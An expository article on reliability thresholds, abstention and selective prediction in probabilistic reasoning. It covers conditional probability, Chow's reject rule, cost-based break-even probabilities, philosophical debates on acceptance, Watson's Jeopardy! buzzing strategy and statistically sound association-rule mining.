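# Reliability Thresholds and Abstention in Probabilistic Reasoning

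## Rules, confidence and the option not to answer

Probabilistic reasoning draws conclusions from premises that usually, but not always, hold. For example, a doctor infers an infection from a fever, and a spam filter infers that an email is junk from a few telltale words. Because any such conclusion could be wrong, whoever builds a system must set its reliability threshold, which is how probable a conclusion must be before the system will state it. Below that threshold, the system abstains, or gives no conclusion. A higher threshold usually makes the stated conclusions more reliable but leaves more cases unanswered.

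Logicians and statisticians have both worked on this trade-off. In the 1960s the philosopher Ernest Adams began developing a logic for inference from premises that are only probable. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces the study of classifiers that may decline to classify to a 1970 paper by Chow.

### A rule as a conditional probability

"Birds normally fly" is a rule of the form "if A, then normally B". Thorn and Schurz (2016), in *Qualitative probabilistic inference under varied entropy levels*, write such a rule as A ⇒ B and interpret it as the claim that the conditional probability P(B|A) is high, for example at least 0.9. Judea Pearl and others in artificial intelligence had earlier interpreted rules as claims that this probability is arbitrarily close to 1. The looser interpretation fits the rules people actually have, and it allows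 each rule to have its own probability.

The conditional probability P(B|A) is the share of A-cases in which B also holds. It equals P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero. Suppose 70% of the balls in a bag are red and 42% are red with a black spot. The rule "if red, then spotted" then has probability 0.42/0.70, or 0.6. In data mining, this quantity is called the "confidence" of a rule. *Causal Inference in Observational Data* (2016) defines the confidence of a rule X ⇒ Y as P(Y|X).

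Two other quantities look like P(B|A), and a threshold that tests either of them will let bad rules through.

The reliability of a rule "if A, then B" is P(B|A), which can be confused with its inverse, P(A|B). Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a malignant tumour, and a test is positive for 8 of those 10 and for 99 of the other 990. The probability of a positive result given a malignancy is 0.80, but the probability of a malignancy given a positive result is 8/107, or about 0.07. A system that stored 0.80 as the reliability of "if positive, then malignant" would be wrong more than nine times in ten when it used the rule.

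A rule can also be given the probability of "not A, or B", which is how elementary logic translates "if A, then B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* shows how this differs from the conditional probability P(B|A), using a fair die. Given an even number, the chance of a six is 1/3. But "the number is odd, or it is a six" is true for four of the six faces, so its probability is 2/3. The probability of "not A, or B" is never lower than P(B|A), because it equals 1 − P(A and not B), while P(B|A) equals 1 − P(A and not B)/P(A), and dividing by P(A) can't make the subtracted term smaller. For a given P(B|A) below 1, the gap grows as A becomes rarer.

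The probability of "not A, or B" can be much higher than the probability of B given A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives an example. Someone is 90% certain that Sue will not get a job offer, and thinks it only 10% likely that she would decline one. "No offer, or she declines" then has probability 0.91, and "no offer, or she accepts" has probability 0.99. A system that tested its rules by checking whether such statements passed a threshold of 0.9 would adopt both "if offered, she declines" and "if offered, she accepts", simply because an offer is unlikely. Rules about faults, frauds and rare diseases also have unlikely conditions, so this mistake does most damage where people most want warnings.

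David Lewis proved in 1976 that, outside trivial cases, no proposition has a probability equal to P(B|A) under every distribution. The probability attached to a rule "if A, then B" is therefore the rate at which B holds among cases of A, and cannot in general also be the probability that some statement is true. It is also conditional on A alone. A struck match will very probably light, but one that was soaked first very probably will not, so the rule's probability applies to a particular case only when nothing else known about the case changes the probability of B.

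### Four places for a cut-off

A designer can apply the cut-off to a rule, an intermediate conclusion, the final answer or the action someone takes based on that answer.

A cut-off on rules is applied before any case arrives. In *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami extracted rules from a retailer's record of what customers bought together. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) describes the usual form of that task as retrieving every rule that reaches both a minimum confidence and a minimum support, where support is the number of records that confirm the rule. A rule that misses either minimum can't be used in any later case, including those in which it would have been right.

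Cut-offs on intermediate conclusions and on final answers both apply case by case, and one system can use both. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes such a system for checking scientific claims. A language model splits the claim into conditions, typically two to four, and marks some of them as critical. A second model scores how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. A condition counts as contradicted if its highest contradiction score reaches a fixed cut-off. If it doesn't, the condition counts as supported if its highest support score reaches another cut-off. Otherwise, the evidence for it counts as missing. The system labels the claim refuted if any critical condition is contradicted, and supported if every critical condition is supported. Otherwise, it answers "not enough information".

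The cut-off on the final answer applies only after that. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction on any critical condition, and the system abstains if that gap is too small. This choice is debatable because one condition with excellent evidence can put the whole answer above the threshold even when another critical condition has no evidence. Abdaljalil and colleagues discuss the obvious alternative of using the smallest gap, which would tie confidence to the weakest condition and usually lead to fewer answers.

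Whoever uses an answer sets the probability threshold for acting on it, based on how bad each possible mistake would be. A diagnosis with a probability of 0.80 may justify a second blood test but fall well short of justifying surgery. The threshold for acting on a claim can also be lower than the threshold for asserting it. A 5% chance of fire is enough reason to clear a building, although it is far too low to justify saying that the building is on fire.

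A chain of reasoning can pass an early cut-off and still fail a later one. For example, if two rules each hold with probability 0.9 and one feeds into the other, the probability of the final conclusion can be below 0.9.

### Abstaining is not denying

Denying a claim means asserting its negation, so the negation must meet the same threshold as any other conclusion. With a threshold of 0.9, a system asserts B when P(B) is at least 0.9, denies B when P(B) is at most 0.1, and abstains otherwise. If P(B) is 0.6, B falls short of the threshold, and "not B", at 0.4, falls further short. Likewise, a system that discards the rule "if A, then normally B" because its probability is 0.6 is not thereby justified in using "if A, then normally not B".

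Franc and colleagues follow common statistical usage in saying that a classifier "rejects" a case when it abstains. In the claim-checking system, "not enough information" is a verdict on the evidence and counts as an error if the evidence did settle the claim, whereas an abstention counts as neither right nor wrong. Abdaljalil and colleagues concede that their score cannot distinguish a condition with no evidence from one with strong evidence on both sides, since the gap is close to zero either way, though someone who receives the declined case would want to know which it was.

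### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Coverage is the share of cases in which the system gives a conclusion. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases, which is the probability that the system answers and is wrong, divided by the probability that it answers. Both depend on the threshold. Calibration is a property of the confidence score that the system compares with the threshold. A score is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that 80% of the claims made at 0.8 are right.

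For example, a system might face 100 cases, with calibrated confidence scores of 0.95 on 40 of them, 0.80 on 30 and 0.60 on 30. It would then expect 2 errors in the first group (5% of 40), 6 in the second (20% of 30) and 12 in the third (40% of 30). Such scores could come from three rules with those probabilities, with each case falling under exactly one rule. In that simple system, a cut-off on rules and a cut-off on answers are equivalent.

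| Threshold | Cases answered | Expected errors | Selective risk | Right answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 8 | 11.4% | 62 | 18 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 38 | 42 |

The last column shows how many right answers are withheld. Going from no threshold to 0.75 avoids 12 errors but withholds 18 answers that would have been right. Going on to 0.90 avoids only 6 more errors and withholds another 24 right answers. Avoiding each further error means withholding more right answers, because the system is now declining cases it is more likely to get right.

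The system's accuracy can be higher than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, every accepted case has at least a 75% chance of being right, but most have a higher chance, and accuracy on the answered cases is 88.6%. Some changes of threshold have no effect, since any value above 0.80 and up to 0.95 accepts the same 40 cases. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) credits to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener from 2010. The curve has no value at zero coverage, because a system that never answers has no answers from which to calculate an error rate. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) sets the reliability of such a system at zero by convention.

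For a threshold to be useful, the scores must separate better cases from worse as well as be calibrated. A system that gave all 100 cases a score of 0.80 would be perfectly calibrated, since 80 of them come out right, but a threshold of 0.75 would accept every case and one of 0.90 would accept none. Cases with the same score can also differ in reliability. The 30 cases at 0.80, for example, might be 15 that are right 95% of the time and 15 that are right 65% of the time. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* that a system can meet a limit on selective risk overall while exposing one group of users to far more errors.

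### Why a higher threshold lowers the expected error rate

In the example, selective risk falls at each step. This happens whenever the score is the true probability of being right and the higher threshold removes some cases. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90, for instance, removes every case with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, so the average risk of the remaining cases is lower. If no case is removed, selective risk stays the same.

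The risk at 0.75 is a weighted average of the risk among the cases a higher threshold keeps and the risk among those it drops: (40/70) × 5% + (30/70) × 20% = 11.4%. Removing the second group leaves a risk of 5%. Aksu proves the general result for a score that gives the true log-odds of being right. Abdaljalil and colleagues prove it from a weaker assumption, that the average error rate of cases between any two thresholds is at least as high as that of cases above the higher one.

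That weaker assumption concerns only the order of the scores. If the scores 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 become 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the system can still reach every row of the table by placing its threshold between the new scores. But the scores no longer match the probability that an answer is correct, so a threshold of 0.90 would accept all 100 cases, with 20 expected errors.

Franc and colleagues prove that, for a given coverage, no way of choosing cases yields a lower selective risk than a cutoff on the true probability. If reaching the target coverage means answering only some of the cases with equal scores, their method picks among them at random. For example, to answer 50 of the 100 cases on average, the system answers all 40 at 0.95 and each of the 30 at 0.80 with probability one third, which gives 4 expected errors.

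These error rates are expected values, and the observed rates can differ. If the 40 cases at 0.95 are independent, there is about a 13% chance of no errors among them and a 14% chance of four or more. In a finite sample, the observed error rate may well rise by chance as the threshold rises. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) guards against this by accepting a threshold only if every stricter threshold also meets the error limit on the sample.

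More data, however, will not fix a bad confidence score. Suppose the 40 cases scored at 0.95 are right only 70% of the time, and the others are unchanged. Answering everything now gives 30 expected errors in 100 cases. A threshold of 0.75 gives 18 in 70, or 26%, and a threshold of 0.90 gives 12 in 40, or 30%. The stricter threshold is worse than the moderate one and no better than having none. Because a confidence score may behave like this, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) treats the choice of a threshold as a problem in which the loss can rise or fall as the threshold increases.

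Real scores vary in how well they order cases. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), language models told to apply stricter thresholds answered less often, and their accuracy rose by roughly 1.1% for every 10% increase in the threshold, a much smaller gain than in the 100-case example. The claim-checking system had mixed results. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, its error rate with the model Flan-T5 fell from 60.5% at full coverage to 49.6% at 80% coverage. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the error rate with the same model rose from 44% to 46.3%. All six language models that Abdaljalil and colleagues tried on PubMedQA had higher error rates at 90% coverage than at full coverage. These increases are small, and the six runs share one evidence-scoring model, so they are hardly six independent findings. But they suggest that the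 system was no more likely to err on the PubMedQA cases this score ranked lowest than on the rest.

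## Choosing a threshold from the costs of error and silence

The 100-case example shows how many errors and withheld answers each threshold produces. Which threshold to use depends on how valuable a right answer is, how much harm a wrong one does, and how much is lost by not answering.

### The break-even probability

Call the gain from a right answer g, the loss from a wrong one l and the cost of abstaining a, all in the same unit. An answer with probability p of being right is worth pg − (1 − p)l on average, while abstaining is worth −a. Answering is therefore better when pg − (1 − p)l > −a, which rearranges to

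p > (l − a)/(g + l).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability, at which answering and abstaining are equally good.

Suppose that in the 100-case example a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −3 and abstaining scores 0. The break-even probability is then 0.75. Answering everything gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, for a total score of 80 − 60 = 20. A threshold of 0.75 gives 62 − 24 = 38, and a threshold of 0.90 gives 38 − 6 = 32. The stricter threshold has the lower error rate, but it excludes the 30 answers at 0.80, each worth 0.20 on average.

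With other costs, a different policy comes out best. In this table the gain from a right answer is always 1.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Cost of abstaining | Break-even probability | Value, answering everything | Value at 0.75 | Value at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 20 | 38 | 32 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.90 | −100 | −10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 8 | −28 |

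In the bottom row, errors cost the same as in the second row, but each abstention costs 1, perhaps because a staff member has to take over the case. That change alone makes answering everything the best of the three policies. If abstaining costs as much as an error, the break-even probability is zero and the system should always answer.

Anyone who inherits a threshold can also use the formula to work out how bad errors must be to justify it. If abstaining carries no penalty, a threshold t makes sense only if a wrong answer is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a right one is good. That ratio is 9 for a threshold of 0.90 and 99 for 0.99. People who test language models can state a threshold and set the penalty for a wrong answer to this ratio times the reward for a right one, which makes the stated threshold the best one for the model to follow.

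### Chow's reject rule

The best-known version of this result comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated recognition as a statistical decision in which the designer assigns a weight to each possible consequence and minimises the expected loss. In the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and a for a rejection. Setting g = 0 and l = 1 in the formula gives a threshold of 1 − a. The machine answers if its chance of error is below a, and otherwise rejects the character. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.80.

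Chow's rule is as general as the formula that includes a gain for a right answer, because only the differences between outcomes affect the threshold. With a gain of 1 for a right answer, a loss of 3 for an error and a score of 0 for abstaining, abstaining is 1 worse than being right and an error is 4 worse. The penalty for abstaining is therefore a quarter of the penalty for an error, and Chow's rule again gives a threshold of 0.75.

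A high enough reject cost rules out abstention. With two possible labels, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a machine will never reject if the reject cost is more than half the cost of an error. With ten digits to choose from, the limit is nine tenths.

Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), added a general relation between errors and rejections that lets a designer calculate the error rate from only the rejection rate at each threshold. The 100 cases show why this works. As the threshold rises, the system first rejects 30 cases with a 40% risk of error, then 30 with a 20% risk and finally 40 with a 5% risk. These groups account for 12, 6 and 2 expected errors, which add up to the 20 expected at full coverage. The designer can calculate this without knowing which answers were wrong, as long as the probabilities are accurate.

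### Conclusions as bets

Some logicians have applied Chow's reasoning about a machine's outputs to belief, asking when a person or program should accept an uncertain statement as true. Kadie (1988), in *Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, treats a tentative conclusion as a decision to bet. Someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver and spins the cylinder, so the probability that the gun will not fire is 5/6. A system that stands to win or lose $1 should bet that it won't fire, because 5/6 is above the break-even probability of 0.5. If the system would win $1 but lose its life, the break-even probability approaches 1 and it should refuse the bet. A program that concludes "the gun will not fire" whenever the probability passes some fixed level below 5/6 would take both bets.

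So Kadie's system concludes that the probability of Tweety flying, given that Tweety is a bird, exceeds the break-even value for the bet, not that Tweety can fly. In Kadie's example, saying that Tweety can fly wins $1.00 if right and loses $1.50 if wrong, so the break-even value is 0.6. Saying that Tweety cannot fly wins $1.50 if right and loses $1.00 if wrong, so its break-even value is 0.4. The probability of flight is about 0.82, so the system bets on flight. When it learns that Tweety is a penguin, it bets against flight. The two break-even values add up to 1, so the system has no reason to abstain unless the probability of flight is exactly 0.6. It should abstain over a range of probabilities only when the break-even values for asserting and denying a claim add up to more than 1, as they do when both are 0.75.

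In *Full Belief*, the philosopher Henry Kyburg argues that the threshold should depend on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain, so bigger stakes do not always call for a higher threshold. Suppose a new antibiotic has a probability of 0.8 of being non-toxic, both in pigs and in humans. The disease it treats kills almost every human who catches it, but pigs nearly always recover. One would give the drug to sick children but not to sick pigs, even though far more is at stake with the children.

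Kadie's level applies to one bet at a time, whereas Kyburg wanted a notion of acceptance that would hold across a class of decisions. If no decision in the class risks more than 99 units to gain one, a statement with a probability above 0.99 is worth acting on in all of them, and treating it as certain leads to the same choices. Someone who accepts at this level that their car will start this afternoon will go ahead with a plan that gains $1 if it starts and costs $50 if it doesn't. A plan that gains $1 but could cost $200 lies outside the class, so the person has to check whether the probability exceeds 200/201.

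Kyburg accepts the uncomfortable consequence that, at an acceptance level of 0.99, a disaster with a probability below 0.01 has an expected cost of zero, however terrible it would be. A 0.5% chance of losing 10,000 units would therefore have no expected cost, although the ordinary calculation gives 50 units. Kyburg answers that contemplating such a disaster may lead a person to consider a wider range of stakes, which raises the acceptance level. But that protects only people who think of the disaster before they settle on a threshold.

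### The objection that thresholds discard information

Bayesians represent beliefs as probabilities and choose actions by expected value. On that view, acceptance is unnecessary and can do harm. A system that states a conclusion because its probability is 0.80 discards that probability, which the recipient may need. Suppose the system in the 100-case example uses a threshold of 0.75 and passes on its 70 answers without probabilities. A recipient who loses 9 on each error would lose 10 overall by using all the answers and gain nothing by ignoring them. With the probabilities, the same recipient could use only the 40 answers at 0.95 and gain 20.

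Kyburg concedes in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* that a person or machine could in principle attach a probability to every statement and never accept anything uncertain. He defends acceptance partly on the grounds that computation is limited, writing in *Probabilistic Acceptance* that life is too short to calculate a degree of belief for everything. Kadie reports Judea Pearl's related view that weighing payoffs in everyday reasoning isn't worth the effort.

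In *Inference and Acceptance*, a reply to Kyburg, Doyle (1994) doubts that acceptance always saves work. By then, researchers had found compact ways to represent probabilities, and Doyle argues that reasoning with them need not take more effort than reasoning in logic. A system must also estimate a probability before comparing it with a threshold, so acceptance saves effort only if later steps treat the conclusion as true instead of carrying the probability along.

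Kyburg's other defence is that reasoning needs settled premises. Engineers designing a tool take the strength of its materials as given, and scientists take as given that a measurement's error is no larger than a certain amount. Even a probability rests on accepted statements. For example, a person assigns a probability of 0.5 to heads on the next toss because they accept that about half of all tosses land heads.

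This dependence also limits how extreme a useful probability can be. A fair coin has a 1 in 4,096 chance of giving 12 heads in 12 tosses. But Kyburg points out that people should not offer thousand-to-one odds against 12 heads if they are only 99% confident that the coin's rate of heads is within two percentage points of one half, because their 1% doubt about the coin matters more than the calculation. For this reason, Kyburg holds evidence to a higher standard than the conclusions drawn from it. In *Full Belief* he tentatively suggests that the level for conclusions should be the square of the level for evidence, so evidence accepted at 0.95 supports conclusions at about 0.90.

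The argument from settled premises is the stronger of the two, but it shows only that a reasoner must accept some statements, not that a system should output bare conclusions. A system can accept statements and still report the probability of each conclusion it draws from them, and there is little reason to withhold that number if the recipient can use it. Accepting statements whose probability exceeds a threshold also leads to the lottery paradox, in which a person accepts that each ticket will lose while knowing that one will win.

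### Why one level rarely suits every use

Kyburg lets the threshold vary between contexts, so that designing a nuclear power plant calls for a higher one than choosing which door to use, but he seems to set only one within each context. Doyle also objects that this is implausible, because conclusions within one context differ in importance. During a consultation, for example, a doctor might accept at 0.95 that a patient prefers morning appointments, but not that the patient can safely take penicillin. Doyle allows that a reasoner may sensibly adopt one threshold as a general policy, but the policy then needs its own justification in terms of costs.

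The right threshold can vary widely within a single task, as it did for IBM's Watson, the computer system that beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Contestants compete on a buzzer for the chance to answer. A correct answer adds the clue's dollar value to their score and a wrong one subtracts it, so the break-even probability would be 0.5 if staying silent carried no penalty. Lenchner's *Knowing what it knows* gives 50% as Watson's usual threshold.

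But staying silent can also hurt a contestant, because an opponent may take the points. In *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013) estimated the effects for an ordinary contestant facing a $1,000 clue early in the game. A right answer raised the contestant's chance of winning the game by about 3.25 percentage points, and leaving the clue to the opponents lowered it by about 0.96. A wrong answer lowered it by about 4.21, because the contestant lost $1,000 and the opponents then had their turn. The formula gives a threshold of (4.21 − 0.96)/(3.25 + 4.21), or about 0.44, so a contestant should sometimes attempt an answer that is more likely wrong than right. Tesauro and colleagues still think a 50% threshold may have been prudent for Watson, because it was slightly overconfident at around that level and its wrong answers often helped opponents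 find the right one.

Near the end of a game, the threshold could change drastically with Watson's score. Tesauro and colleagues calculated it for a $2,000 clue, the last before the final round, with the human players on $13,000 and $6,600. The confidence Watson needed to buzz was 0.12 if its score was just below $13,000 and 0.65 if it was just above. At $23,000 it should never buzz. At $25,000 it should buzz whatever its confidence, because a right answer would put its score beyond the reach of either opponent and a wrong one would not reduce its chance of winning.

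The dollar gain and loss were the same at each of these scores. Only their effect on the chance of winning changed, and a threshold based on dollars would not have reflected this. Even so, Tesauro and colleagues guess that the special calculations for late buzzing added only 0.5 to 1 percentage point to Watson's win rate. A fixed threshold can be badly wrong in some situations but do little harm overall if those situations are rare.

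*Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (Tammet, 2026) describes a theorem prover that handles rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly, unless they are penguins", and tests a fixed cut-off in an artificial model. In the model, a rule's conclusion has a probability of 0.9 if no exception applies and gets no support from the rule otherwise. If the exception has probability β, the conclusion therefore has probability 0.9(1 − β). The loss is c for acting on a false conclusion and 1 − c for failing to act on a true one, so the break-even probability is c.

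Tammet compared this cost-based decision with a fixed policy of using the rule whenever β is below 0.5, that is, whenever the conclusion's probability is above 0.45. The two policies agreed only at c = 0.45, one of the three settings. The cost-based policy uses the rule until β reaches about 0.78 at c = 0.20 and about 0.22 at c = 0.70. If the exception's probability, β, is 0.4, the conclusion's probability is 0.54, so the fixed policy acts at all three settings, although acting is a mistake at c = 0.70. The model generated its outcomes from the formula that the cost-based policy uses, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but cannot show how often real costs lie far from 0.45.

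### Disputed and unknown costs

All of this assumes that someone can state the costs of errors and abstentions. Franc and colleagues note that this is hard when the two are measured in different units. A hospital may have no agreed way to compare a missed tumour with an hour of a radiologist's time.

People who cannot agree on an exact ratio of costs to benefits may still agree on a range. Kyburg describes a class of decisions in which the ratio always lies between 1:3 and 3:1. For these decisions, a probability of 0.75 has the same effect as certainty, and a probability of 0.25 has the same effect as zero. The exact ratio matters only for statements whose probabilities fall between the two.

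The same approach can narrow a dispute. Suppose one party in the 100-case example thinks a wrong answer is 3 times as bad as a right one is good, and another thinks it is 9 times as bad. Their thresholds are 0.75 and 0.90. Both would answer the 40 cases at 0.95 and decline the 30 at 0.60, so they disagree only about the 30 at 0.80. They can settle those by deciding whether an error is more than 4 times as bad as a right answer is good. If they can't decide, answering the disputed cases would gain 6 if the first party is right and lose 30 if the second is. That is a good reason to decline them, unless the first party's figure is much more credible.

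A designer can also avoid stating costs by limiting the error rate and answering as many cases as the limit allows. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes a target of roughly this kind. To compete with champions, a system would have to answer about 70% of the questions and get more than 80% of those answers right. Alternatively, the designer can fix the coverage and minimise errors, which suits an office whose staff can review only 30 cases in every 100. Chow considered this version in 1957, when he described minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate.

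Franc and colleagues prove that stated costs, a fixed error limit and a fixed coverage all lead to the same kind of rule. The system answers cases whose risk of error is below a cut-off and, where necessary, chooses at random among cases exactly at it. With a limit of 10% on selective risk, the system in the 100-case example would answer all 40 cases at 0.95 and a random two thirds of the 30 at 0.80. That gives 60 answers with 6 expected errors.

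A 10% error limit is thus not the same as a threshold of 0.90. The limit applies to the average, so safer answers can offset riskier ones. It also implies a judgment about how bad errors are, because answering cases at 0.80 makes sense only if an error is at most 4 times as bad as a right answer is good. This ratio changes with the mix of cases. If 80 of the 100 cases were at 0.95 and the other 20 at 0.60, the same limit would let the system answer two thirds of the cases at 0.60, which is worthwhile only if an error is at most 1.5 times as bad as a right answer is good. The additional easy cases would have lowered the standard for hard ones, even though nobody's view of the harm an error does had changed. Whoever sets an error limit, including one enforced by tuning the threshold on past data, should therefore check the least certain answers it allows as well as the average.

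## Deciding which rules are reliable enough to keep

A cost-based threshold can help select rules only if the designer knows how reliable each rule is. The designer usually has to estimate this from past cases, and the estimate can be misleading. The sample may be small, or the rule may have been chosen from many candidates because it did well by chance. The conclusion may be common whether or not the condition holds, or the rule may fail in a subgroup. The designer should check for these problems before discarding any rules.

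### Support and confidence

Association-rule mining, the standard way to extract rules from data, keeps the rules that reach both a minimum support and a minimum confidence. *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) describes a program that first searches a shop's sales records for every set of items that customers buy together often enough to reach the minimum support. The program then splits each set into a condition and a conclusion, and keeps the splits that reach the minimum confidence. The first step is manageable because adding an item to a set can never raise its support. If too few customers buy both tea and doughnuts, the program can ignore every larger set that contains the two.

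Confidence, by contrast, can rise or fall when a rule gains a condition. In an example from *Beyond Market Baskets* (Brin, Motwani and Silverstein, 1997), 52% of coffee buyers also buy doughnuts, but only 44% of those who buy both coffee and tea do. A minimum confidence of 0.50 would keep the general rule and drop the narrower one, although the narrower one is the better guide to customers who buy both drinks.

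### Allowing for sample size

A rule that held in 9 of 10 cases and a rule that held in 900 of 1,000 both have an estimated reliability of 0.9, but the first estimate is much less certain. The exact binomial confidence bound, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, measures this uncertainty. For a rule that held in x of n cases, the one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which the chance of x or more successes in n cases is exactly 5%. For 9 successes in 10, this means solving

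10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.05,

which gives a lower bound of about 0.61. For 900 successes in 1,000, the bound is about 0.88. If the first rule's true reliability were below 0.61, it would hold in 9 or more of 10 cases less than 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and equally likely to be successes.

Even a perfect record is weak evidence if it is short. The lower bound on the reliability of a rule with no exceptions in n cases is 0.05 to the power 1/n. This is 0.74 for 10 cases and does not reach 0.90 until n is 29.

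The break-even formula uses the probability that the rule will succeed next time, and the lower bound is a deliberately cautious substitute for it. Someone who starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then sees 9 successes in 10 trials, should give the next success a probability of (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.83. If the break-even probability is 0.75, using the rule is worthwhile on average, even though its lower bound is only 0.61. Requiring the lower bound to exceed 0.75 makes sense for a designer who especially wants to avoid a bad rule that would repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, but it also rejects some good rules with short records.

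### The luckiest of many rules

Suppose a program tests 1,000 candidate rules on 10 cases each, and every rule has a true reliability of 0.7. On average, 121 of them will hold in 9 cases and 28 in all 10. A minimum confidence of 0.9 keeps these 149 rules, which were right in 92% of their test cases but will be right in only 70% of new ones.

Using the lower bound does not fully solve this problem. For a rule chosen in advance, the bound has at most a 5% chance of being above the rule's true reliability. But a program that looks for the best records will pick the 28 rules with perfect records, and their lower bound of 0.74 is above their true reliability.

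Real searches cover far more candidates. Webb describes retail data in *Filtered-top-k Association Discovery* with 16,470 items, which allow more than 10¹⁹ rules with up to four items in the condition. With so many candidates, some will have impressive records by chance. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) point out in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* that a test with a 5% error rate will pass about 5,000 of every 100,000 spurious patterns.

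The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of rules tested. With 1,000 rules, 5% becomes 0.005%. The lower bound for 10 successes in 10 then drops from 0.74 to 0.37, while the bound for 900 in 1,000 drops only from 0.88 to 0.86. The correction therefore has little effect where there is plenty of data. On the retail data, Webb used an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ for rules with one condition and far lower rates for longer rules, and 19,391 rules still passed.

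Another remedy is to search for rules in one part of the data and retest them on a held-out set. In the example, the 149 selected rules would hold in about 7 of 10 new cases on average, so most would fail the retest. About 22 would still succeed 9 or 10 times by luck, so some correction is still needed, but only for the 149 rules retested.

Webb's tests only check whether the condition and conclusion are associated. A designer with a reliability threshold of 0.9 needs evidence that P(B|A) itself is at least 0.9, and should therefore compare the corrected lower bound with the threshold. This bound applies to individual rules, and limiting the error rate of a whole system is a separate task.

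### Comparing a rule with the base rate

A rule can be highly reliable even when its condition makes its conclusion less likely. Suppose 95% of a company's parcels arrive on time, but only 90% of those sent abroad do. The rule "if sent abroad, then on time" has a reliability of 0.90 and would pass a minimum confidence of 0.85. Yet parcels sent abroad are twice as likely to be late as the company's parcels overall (10% versus 5%).

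To detect this, the designer can divide the rule's reliability by the base rate of its conclusion, P(B). The result is the rule's lift, which for the parcels is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. A lift below 1 means the condition lowers the chance of the conclusion. Brin and colleagues give the example of a shop where 25% of customers buy tea, 90% buy coffee and 20% buy both. The rule "if tea, then coffee" has a reliability of 0.80, but its lift is 0.89.

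A search can return huge numbers of such rules. In Covtype, a benchmark dataset of 581,012 records, Webb found that the 197,183,686 rules with the highest support all had conditions that made their conclusions less likely. The first was that if the attribute ST15 is 0, so is the attribute ST07. Each attribute is 0 in almost every record, so the rule has a reliability above 0.999. But ST15 is 0 in all 105 records where ST07 is not. Only three records have any other value of ST15, so the condition barely lowers the probability that ST07 is 0, and the rule is better described as useless than as misleading.

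A rule with a lift below 1 may still be needed, though, to stop the system from drawing a conclusion from the base rate alone. Suppose the parcel company's system has a reliability threshold of 0.92. It can predict that an ordinary parcel will arrive on time, but it should abstain when a parcel is going abroad. If the designer deletes the rule about foreign parcels because its reliability of 0.90 is below the threshold, the system will fall back on the base rate of 0.95 and predict that those parcels will arrive on time too.

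Support is a poor substitute for these comparisons. Webb describes another Covtype rule whose condition applied to only six records, and whose conclusion held in all six. The rule's lift was about 361, so the conclusion's base rate was below 0.3%, and the chance of it holding in all six records by luck was less than one in a quadrillion. The condition is clearly informative, but a minimum support high enough to keep the search manageable would have excluded the rule. It is less clear whether the rule is reliable, because the lower bound on its success rate is only 0.61, before any correction for the search.

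### Exceptional subgroups and the choice of reference class

A rule's reliability is an average over all the cases that meet its condition. Hämäläinen and Webb give an imaginary database in which 500 patients play sports and 400 of them do not have heart disease, so the rule "if the patient plays sports, then no heart disease" has a reliability of 0.80. But 60 of the 500 also smoke, and only 40 of those 60 are free of heart disease, so the rule's reliability is 0.67 for smokers and 0.82 for the other 440. With a threshold of 0.75, a system should use the rule for non-smokers and abstain for smokers. Hämäläinen and Webb note that mining programs do not usually search for conditions that weaken a rule.

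Some exceptions appear only when two conditions occur together, so a designer who checks each condition separately would miss them. In the same database, about 70% of women and about 70% of patients with stress are free of heart disease, which matches the base rate, but only about 62% of women with stress are.

A reference class is the group whose frequency a system uses for an individual case. A patient, for example, belongs to many classes, which may have different rates of disease. Narrower classes reflect more information about the patient but contain fewer records. The narrowest possible class contains only the patient, whose outcome the system is trying to predict.

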